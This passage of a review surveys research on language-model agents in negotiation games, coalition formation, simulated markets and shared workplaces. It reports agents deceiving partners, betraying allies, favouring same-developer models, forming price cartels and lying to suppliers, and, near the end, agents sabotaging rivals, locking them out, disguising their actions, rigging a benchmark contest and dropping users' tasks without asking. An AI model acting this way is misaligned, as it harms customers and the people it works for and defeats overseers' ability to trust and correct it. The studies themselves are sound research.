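| Promises of troops received per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Four equal players would each win a quarter of the games. People won much more often than that, and their win rate was statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's.

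People received more than five promises of troops for each one they gave, while Gemini gave about two for each one it received. Gemini won as often as people did, so giving support can't have seriously hurt its chances, unless better play elsewhere made up for it.

The paper's introduction and detailed table report that 73.5 percent of people's conversations ended in a deal, but its main results report 83.5 percent. By either figure, people closed fewer deals than the agents.

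The paper's abstract also describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents, but the evidence supports this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If people and the reference agents were equally reliable, a difference in agreements kept at least as large as the one observed would appear 43 percent of the time (p = 0.43). The evidence that people made more counteroffers than the reference agents is borderline (p = 0.057).

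O'Neill and colleagues also used the agents' private notes to estimate how often agents deceived one another. Another language model, used as a judge, found deception in 20 percent of the reference agents' conversations and 31 percent of Gemini's. The game's wording may have encouraged deception, since the instructions called the action that started a conversation "collude" and told the agents to adapt their deals strategically.

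### What bans and prompts changed

To find out how much talking mattered, O'Neill and colleagues changed one reference agent at a time and left its opponents alone. They used 162 starting positions for each version:

| Change to one agent | Games won | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% | 0.024 |
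| Told to seek troops from others | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

An agent that couldn't negotiate while the other three still could won only about half as often as before. Its position was close to that of the excluded party in the split game. In the Diplomacy games between copies of Cicero, by contrast, meaningful messages gained a player almost nothing. O'Neill and colleagues designed their game to need less tactical skill, so alliances can have more effect on the result.

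Keeping to one partner also seemed to hurt, but that difference could be due to chance. The agent won fewer games even though it kept more of its agreements (77 percent compared with 71).

Each of the three prompts meant to improve bargaining raised the win rate by 9 or 10 percentage points. The agent told to favour itself closed as many deals as before, but it accepted fewer without a counteroffer. The agent told to seek troops received nearly twice as many promises of troops per deal. When the prompt encouraged deception, the share of conversations with deceptive messages rose from 21 to 83 percent, and the share of agreements kept fell from 71 to 62 percent.

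The evidence for any single prompt is moderate. Testing several changes makes it more likely that one will seem to work by luck, and none of the five p-values is below 0.01, the threshold under a simple correction for five comparisons. All three prompts also succeeded against agents that agreed to almost everything. The prompts can't help everyone at once, because if all four players followed the same one, each would still win a quarter of the games on average.

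A prompt can also change whom agents choose as partners. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V3 play governments and companies in a dispute over semiconductor export controls. None of the 77 coalitions formed under the standard instructions included both American and Chinese parties. When agents were asked to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included both.

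## 2024 to 2026: whether coalitions of language models hold together

A prompt can get language-model agents to form a coalition, but the coalition will last only while its members prefer it to their alternatives. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied this as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. Six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round the agents considered whether to stay or move, and at most one moved. A run ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

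Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. All three models date from early 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of asking an agent for its preference: directly, with a request to reason step by step, and with a method they call Coalition-of-Thought. The last takes the agent through each group's skills, how well those skills fit together, how well the group would perform and how much effort coordination would take. Each method had 400 runs:

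| Method | Runs judged Nash-stable | Same preference when asked again | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

With Coalition-of-Thought, the share of stable runs fell from 82.3 percent with four agents to 57.2 percent with ten. When all six agents used Claude, 81.2 percent of runs were stable, but the agents answered fewer questions correctly than the groups that mixed models.

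### Agents that should have stayed alone

Guo and colleagues also give a formula for what a coalition of k agents is worth:

v(S) = average of the best score in each skill − 0.15 × k^1.3

The first part rewards a group for having an expert in each skill, and the second is the cost of coordination. Members share the value equally. In the paper's example, agent 1 is best at mathematics, agent 2 at facts and agent 3 at logic. Guo and colleagues give the values for a pair and for all three, to show that a larger group can have more skills and still be worth less. They don't give the values for agents working alone, which follow from the same formula:

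| Coalition | Value | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent does best by itself, so the example contains no reason to form a coalition at all.

The experiments have the same problem. By the formula, each of the six agents gets between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone but at most 0.19 in a pair. Even if a pair's combined skills were all perfect, each member would get only 0.32. The only Nash-stable structure is therefore all six working alone. Yet the runs ended with 2.8 coalitions on average. If that average covers every run, at most 36 percent of runs can have ended with everyone alone, about half the reported rate of stability.

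The likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move, without checking the answers against the formula. Their results for a simple "greedy" rule support this explanation. Under this rule, each agent joins whichever coalition gives it the largest share. According to the formula, this should leave every agent alone and every run stable, but they report stability in only 52.1 percent of runs.

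The 73.2 percent figure therefore measures how often the agents said they were content. This is still useful because an agent that is content has no reason to leave. The agents may have been right to prefer being in a group, because the coordination cost in the formula is an assumption and the mixed groups answered questions well. But the figure doesn't show that better prompting helped agents find the coalitions with the highest payoffs for them.

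### Consistent preferences are not enough

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to how consistently the agents choose. They assume that an agent reliably picks the better of two coalitions only when its shares in them differ by more than a margin of error, which they estimate at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Their proof that a stable structure exists requires, among other conditions, a margin below 0.04, so it doesn't cover any of these models.

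They therefore derive a minimum probability of stability instead. Of about 15 decisions in a run, they treat five as close calls, on which an agent is consistent 86 percent of the time, and ten as easy, with 98 percent consistency. They multiply these together with the chance that consistent agents reach a stable structure:

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The observed 73.2 percent is well above this minimum, but the 0.90 used to calculate the minimum comes from the experiment itself. It is the share of consistent runs that ended stable. The theory alone guarantees only 0.38 for that factor, which would lower the minimum to about 15 percent. It is also unclear why agents changed their preference 36 percent of the time when asked directly, because Guo and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.

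Perfectly consistent agents can also fail to settle into a stable coalition. In an example from the paper's appendix, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone, a weak one 0.25, and the two together 0.63, or about 0.32 each if split equally. The weak agent always wants to join the strong one and the strong one always wants to leave, so more predictable agents would repeat this cycle more reliably.

### A simulated Flemish government

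Coalitions simulated with language models are more realistic when the models imitate real political parties, and the results can be compared with a public record. After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, three parties formed a government: the nationalist N-VA (35 seats), the Christian democratic CD&V (19) and the liberal Open Vld (16). *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated their talks on 22 policy areas.

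Developers train most language models to be agreeable and politically neutral, which makes them poor at representing a party. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore trained a separate version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for each party. A model turned passages of the party's manifesto into questions a citizen might ask, each with two answers. The first stated the party's promise in the first person, and the second was evasive or argued from an opposing ideology. The party's agent first learned to imitate the first kind of answer. Direct preference optimisation then made it more likely to give that kind and less likely to give the second. During the talks, each agent could also look up relevant passages in its own manifesto.

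The party agents bargained through an agent playing the *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks in Belgium, rather than directly with one another. They presented their positions to the formateur, which drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. The formateur ran on N-VA's trained model, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. Van Mulders and colleagues chose that model because the largest party usually leads such talks, and because an untrained formateur had favoured moderate parties in early tests.

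Another model, Qwen3.6, then traced each clause of the final agreement back to the parties' opening positions and manifestos, and checked whether it appeared in the agreement that the real parties signed. Over three simulations it classified 2,629 clauses:

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | In the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, kept intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
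| A manifesto, but weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Competing proposals, combined | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Neither | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All clauses | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

More than a quarter of the clauses had no basis in any manifesto. One set an invented target of 1.15 percent of national product for education. No human checked Qwen's labels.

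Van Mulders and colleagues scored each party's influence by giving it three points for a clause kept intact, two for a weakened clause and one for a share in a combined clause. N-VA got 40 percent of the points, CD&V 32 percent and Open Vld 28 percent. Their shares of the three parties' combined seats were 50, 27 and 23 percent. Real coalitions also tend to give small parties a larger share of ministries than of seats, but the comparison is loose because a clause on animal welfare earns as many points as one on education. N-VA may also have led partly because its model wrote every draft. Running the talks again with a different party's model as formateur would test this.

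### Did the bargaining add anything?

A full or partial match of 46 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many manifesto promises end up in coalition agreements anyway. An earlier study, *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024), provides a rough comparison. It used GPT-4 to compare almost 19,000 statements from the manifestos of governing parties in six other European countries with the agreements those parties signed. Across all six countries, 13 percent of the statements were fully in the agreement and another 45 percent were partly in it.

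By that standard, copying sentences at random from the partners' manifestos might match a real agreement as well as the simulation did, or better. The comparison is inconclusive because the two studies used different countries and labelling models. But the clauses the simulation kept intact from a manifesto did no better than the average manifesto statement in the earlier study.

Moghimifar and colleagues tested the value of simulated bargaining more directly. Two agents running on GPT-3.5 negotiated over each statement for up to three rounds. They could support, oppose or reword it, or trade a concession on one statement for support on another, and they received feedback on how closely their results matched the real agreement. The agents' predictions scored 46.5 out of 100 on average, on a measure that gives equal weight to statements that were included, partly included and left out. The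 same model scored 45.7 when it predicted each statement's outcome without negotiation. García and colleagues found a similar result in the Scottish sports-complex game, where one agent working alone did as well as six.

Neither simulation tested whether a coalition would hold. Van Mulders and colleagues fixed the three partners in advance, and no agent could walk out or approach a fourth party. In reality, each partner could make a strong threat to walk out, because no two of the three together had the 63 seats needed for a majority in the 124-seat parliament.

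Once a government is in office, its majority also depends on individual members voting with their parties. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) had four small language models play legislators who debated and voted on 100 fictional bills. Legislators elected from party lists voted with their party 94 to 100 percent of the time, but their instructions told them to consider only the party's position. Legislators elected by a district also had local interests to consider. When those conflicted with the party line, Qwen3-14B legislators followed the district 6 percent of the time and Gemma 4 12B legislators 54 percent. Debate had little effect, as at most 5.2 percent of legislators who had taken a side switched before the vote. Party unity therefore depended mainly on the instructions and the choice of model.

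### Compromises written by a language model

A language model can also help a coalition form by finding a text that its members will accept. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. Each agent has an ideal text and starts in a coalition of its own. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts. In the simplest version, an agent joins the new coalition if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

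The worked example has three agents, A, B and C, whose ideals lie 9, 6 and 8 units from the status quo. The mediator offers B and C a text that is 1 unit from each of their ideals. Both accept, and because they are two of the three agents, the process stops with A left out. The distances in the example imply that the compromise is only 4 units from A's ideal, closer than the status quo, so A would have accepted it too, but the process ended before the mediator offered it to A.

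Briman and colleagues then simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 agents, each with an ideal sentence of at most 15 words on how to deal with global warming. The mediator used GPT-3.5 to write sentences that combined two coalitions' positions. Software turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning and picked the one closest to the average of the two positions, weighted toward the larger coalition.

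| What the mediator proposed | Average rounds to reach a majority |
|---|---|
| The best of ten combined sentences | 4.8 to 5.5, depending on the prompt |
| A single combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Combining the positions produced most of the improvement, and choosing among ten versions added a little more. The agents were formulas that voted by distance, so the results don't show that people would accept these sentences.

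The agents also compare each proposal only with the status quo, not with rival offers. In the split game, this would mean B accepting any positive amount and ignoring C's better bid. Briman and colleagues leave strategic behaviour for later work, including agents that lie about their ideals. Such a lie could work because the mediator aims for an average. For example, an agent that wants a carbon tax of 50 dollars and faces one that wants 30 could claim to want 70 and get 50.

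In another test, members could leave for a new coalition only if enough of their current partners approved the proposal. This rule produced compromises closer to what members wanted. But when agents never accepted anything worse than the status quo, some groups still had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

### When only one can win

In *So Long Sucker*, a board game for four players, every alliance must eventually end because only the last player left wins. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented the game in 1950, according to *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of its endgames. Players take turns adding coloured chips to piles and capture piles for themselves. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless someone donates one, so players need allies.

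*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports games that four language models played in January 2026. When each player started with three chips, GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of games and Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent. With seven chips, which made games about three times as long, Gemini won 70 percent and GPT-OSS won 20 percent. The four models' win rates in the longer games are all multiples of ten, so they may come from as few as ten games.

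One of Gemini's tactics was to offer to hold an ally's chips in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them, then announced that the bank was closed and won. When four copies of Gemini played one another in 16 games, none mentioned a bank, and they talked about taking turns to capture piles. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this isn't evidence of cooperation, because four equal players would do the same however they behaved. The change in what they wrote is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether Gemini recognised its copies or met players who would not hand over their chips.

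The game then opened to the public. In each game, one person played against three models, and people won 535 of the 605 games they finished. Only about one session in ten reached the end, but in 99 percent of the games people abandoned after starting to play, they had not been eliminated, so they rarely quit because they were losing. The opponents were mostly small or older models, so stronger ones might do better.

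The three models could have joined forces against the person, but when they captured a pile, they used it against another model 86 percent of the time. Two of a model's three opponents were models, so choosing targets at random would have given 67 percent at the start of a game, and less as models dropped out. Hughes and colleagues' learning agents also failed to form alliances that would have benefited them.

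Other games give players a reason to treat their allies well by letting the losers choose the winner. In *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, language models talk in public and in private and vote each other out until two are left. The eliminated players then vote for one of the two. *A Game of Bots* describes a game in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, kept an alliance secret and misled the other players about it to influence a vote. This example came from a search for the most frightening messages in the logs, so it doesn't show how often such deception occurs.

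*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ran 999 games of a similar contest with 49 models. In each game, seven players with anonymised names went through five rounds of private talks, public speeches and votes. The five eliminated players then chose the winner from the remaining two. A player can survive a round by betraying an ally, but can lose that ally's vote at the end as a result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 45 percent of its games (68 of 152), compared with the 14 percent expected if all seven players were equal. The ranking counts only wins, so it doesn't show whether the winners had kept their promises.

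In finals between models from different companies, eliminated players from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than other voters were. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's models individually, it could have been due to chance. Names were anonymised, but voters may have recognised a familiar style or found arguments like their own more convincing. They may also have been rewarding an ally from earlier rounds.

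Murphy points out that this preference undermines the ranking, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. OpenAI had more models in the games than any other company, so GPT-5.5 often had voters inclined to favour it, although the preference is probably too small to explain most of its lead. In a market where agents from one developer represent competing principals, even a slight preference could steer deals towards some of those principals without anyone having agreed to it.

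## 2025 to 2026: agents in shared markets and workplaces

In most of the games described so far, agents played for points. Since late 2025, researchers have also put language-model agents into markets and workplaces, where the agents trade people's belongings, compete for customers and share computers.

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, like two people who keep stepping to the same side of a corridor. Conflict occurs when agents' goals differ and they miss a deal that would have suited them all better than fighting. In collusion, agents cooperate against others, such as customers. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, a private channel may help agents avoid collisions, but it also lets them fix prices.

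### Trading for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long market in December 2025, in which copies of Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a chat channel, where no human could step in or approve a deal.

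Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

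The mixed markets showed what a weaker agent costs its principal:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

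The median item sold for 12 dollars, so the price differences were about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at 60 dollars and buyers bid it up to 65. Haiku listed the same ruby at 40 and lowered the price to 35.

Anthropic also reports that items averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. More than half of that $5.55 gap probably came from differences in the goods, because a Haiku buyer paid only about $2.45 more than an Opus buyer for the same item.

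People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. However, deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near the middle of the scale. People also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

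This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. Even if two thirds of people preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would fail to detect that preference more than half the time. However, participants could compare all four sets of results, which ordinary customers could not do. A customer who saw only that Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 could not know that Opus would have sold it for $65.

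In Anthropic's study, telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In O'Neill and colleagues' board game, short prompts about bargaining raised an agent's win rate by 9 or 10 percentage points. A small effect is harder to detect in Anthropic's study because it compared people who had chosen their own instructions and were selling different things, while O'Neill and colleagues changed the prompt and replayed the same starting positions.

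The agents also knew little about the people they worked for. One bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this weakness in a second market, in which employees from six offices each gave away a book. After chatting with its principal for about five minutes, each agent predicted how that person would rank ten books. The predictions matched the principals' own rankings on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

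Anthropic considers that good for such a short conversation, and found that the agents traded well with what they knew. The market fell short mainly because they knew too little about people's tastes. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. An agent bargaining for someone else has only an estimate of what that person wants, whereas theories of bargaining usually assume that each party knows what it wants.

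### When traders know too much

An agent that knows its principal well must still withhold some of that knowledge from the other side. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, asks whether a market can distribute scarce goods efficiently and fairly without making participants reveal everything they know and want. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested what happens when participants see everything.

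One of their three settings was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one item. All six were copies of the same model, and they each submitted one price simultaneously. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Trading stopped at the first pair that failed this test.

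Suppose the buyers value the item at 90, 70 and 50 dollars, and the sellers' costs are 20, 40 and 45. If all three pairs trade, they gain 70 + 30 + 5 = 105 dollars. Now suppose everyone can see these numbers. The buyers notice that no seller has a cost above 45, so no buyer bids more than 50. The sellers notice that two buyers would pay 70 or more, so no seller asks for less than 60. The highest bid is then below the lowest asking price, so nobody trades.

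Something like this happened in the experiment. Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 such markets with each of ten models. In one condition, agents saw only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they saw the exact amounts as well. These are the results for five of the models:

| Share of possible gains achieved | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
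| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The losses came from the agents' prices rather than from poor matching. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs the software formed could have achieved more than 99 percent of the possible gains if they had all traded. With exact values, sellers on all ten models set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six combinations also did worse with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

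The agents may have been acting reasonably. When a buyer would pay up to 90 and a seller would accept as little as 20, any price in between is reasonable if both expect it, but these agents had to name their prices at the same time and couldn't discuss them.

In the second setting, two agents traded two kinds of goods and could send up to eight messages between them. Suppose A values X at 2 dollars and Y at 4, while B values X at 6 and Y at 2. If A gives two X for two Y, A gains 4 dollars and B gains 8. If A offers one X instead of two for the two Y, A gains 6 and B gains 2, so their combined gain falls from 12 to 8. B may still accept because it gains from the trade.

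Erdogan and colleagues call such counteroffers extractive. In markets where B had the better opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 per negotiation when it knew only the order of the other side's preferences, and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. B's gains rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, but A's fell by 22.5 percent. Across all markets, GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, because the exact values helped it find good swaps it had been missing. With ten kinds of goods to swap, knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

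In the third setting, a buyer and a seller haggled over one price. With exact values and six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 always agreed, but sellers took 98.7 percent of the gain when they wrote first and 17.4 percent when the buyer did. Much of this difference comes from the rules, because the party that writes first also writes the fifth message, which contains the last possible offer. The other party can then only accept or refuse, and a purely self-interested responder would accept even a tiny share of the gain. Most other models divided the gain more evenly.

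These agents used what they knew about the other side to demand more, unlike the Qwen model in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, which mainly used it to please the buyer. Who receives the information also matters. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a mediator whose goal was the largest total gain, the results were close to the best possible.

### Sellers that fix prices

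Selling agents can also gain by cooperating against their customers. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs did this without communicating, by punishing any program that undercut the others. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude.

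Anthropic tested larger groups in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Customers in this kind of market buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they colluded on prices. In the first round, one wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

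A price agreement should be harder to keep as the number of sellers grows. Suppose n sellers share a profit of P equally in each round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of P once, but then gets nothing if they respond with a price war. With a discount factor of d, keeping the agreement pays only if

(P / n) / (1 − d) ≥ P

which means that d must be at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Eight agents can therefore sustain a cartel only if they care a lot about future rounds, or if they don't look for the chance to undercut.

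When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices don't prove it, because fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price. The test for collusion is how far the price stayed above 10, and Anthropic gives no figure. If it stayed well above 10, the result would be harder to police than the private agreements, because investigators would have no messages to find.

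### Cartels at the vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has looked for price-fixing in successive models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

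The solo test and the Arena are easy to confuse. Claude Opus 5's balance of 11,182 dollars is an average from solo games, not what it earned against rivals in the Arena. Both the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) list it as a solo result.

Conduct changed sharply from one model to the next during 2026:

| Date of report | Models | Price-fixing |
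|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Still joined cartels, but less than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

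Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had deceived others and sought power over them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which also earned less money.

Some of this behaviour returned with Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one game, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Early in one run it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs attributes such behaviour to training that rewards it.

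The five Arena games in that round were too few to show how much more Fable 5 colluded than Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, although a larger share of its emails were attempts to coordinate prices. Despite proposing cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena games behind both rivals.

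In the July round, the agents wrote to one another under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models, but not which model used which name. They could also complain to a manager, who always replied that someone might or might not act on the report, and never took any action.

*Claude Opus 5 became "ruthless" running a vending machine* (Syzov, 2026), a news report in Ukrainian, describes one cartel from this round. Every agent was paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. If each agent sold 20 bottles a day at $2.15, each would make a daily profit of $13.00, while an agent that took all 60 sales at $2.14 would make $38.40.

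Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it wouldn't complain to the manager, because it regarded the move as competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the manager and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Andon Labs' count, as reported by TechCrunch and relayed by TechFeed. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't mention it for a week, while Opus 5 and Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing.

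A broken agreement harms the partner that relied on it, but customers may benefit if the agreement was a cartel. Sol's betrayal saved customers only a cent a bottle. In Ray's cartel, the firms stayed together because they looked ahead. These agents either didn't look that far ahead or expected to gain enough before their rivals reacted.

In September, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, finishing with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The newer models had stopped combining against customers, but all three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about 21% lower than they really were.

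### Agents that share a workplace

Agents can also fail when they want the same result. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. Each agent could propose changes to a shared set of files, and the group had a forum for discussion. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned the ones that did. Groups of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had fewer conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

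Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference, and every group produced a bad game. Agents did better when they could divide the work into separate parts. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working alone found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the group's finds were in parts the lone agents had not been told to search. In the parts both searched, the group and the lone agents used a similar amount of computing per flaw.

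Another problem is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their own versions of the project the same name. In another test, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. That failure was partly a conflict, since the agents were competing to get their own jobs done first.

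The same habit could disrupt coalition bargaining. If three copies in the split game each approached the next party on the list, A would approach B, B would approach C and C would approach A, leaving all three without a partner.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic created a more serious conflict by giving three copies of a model tasks they could not all complete. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared computer. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model and let each run last four hours.

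Three people had given three agents conflicting instructions, and none of the agents had seen the others' instructions. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though they could have found an innocent explanation. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own by shutting down rival programs, locking other agents out and disguising what they were doing.

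Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

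In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. They apologised in notes to one another, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. However, the 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended. Some Mythos agents first won by locking the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. In a real company, the agents' actions might cause damage before they reversed them.

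Mythos 5 agents sometimes settled the matter with a contest. They agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure which version ran best and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. When it won, the other two accepted the result and the fighting ended, but they gave up their users' tasks without asking the users first.

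A truce may also be easier to reach between copies of one model than between agents from different developers. Three copies reason alike, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others. With mixed models, two agents might instead work together against the third. Anthropic's four categories don't show whether any pair did this.

### From simulations to real money

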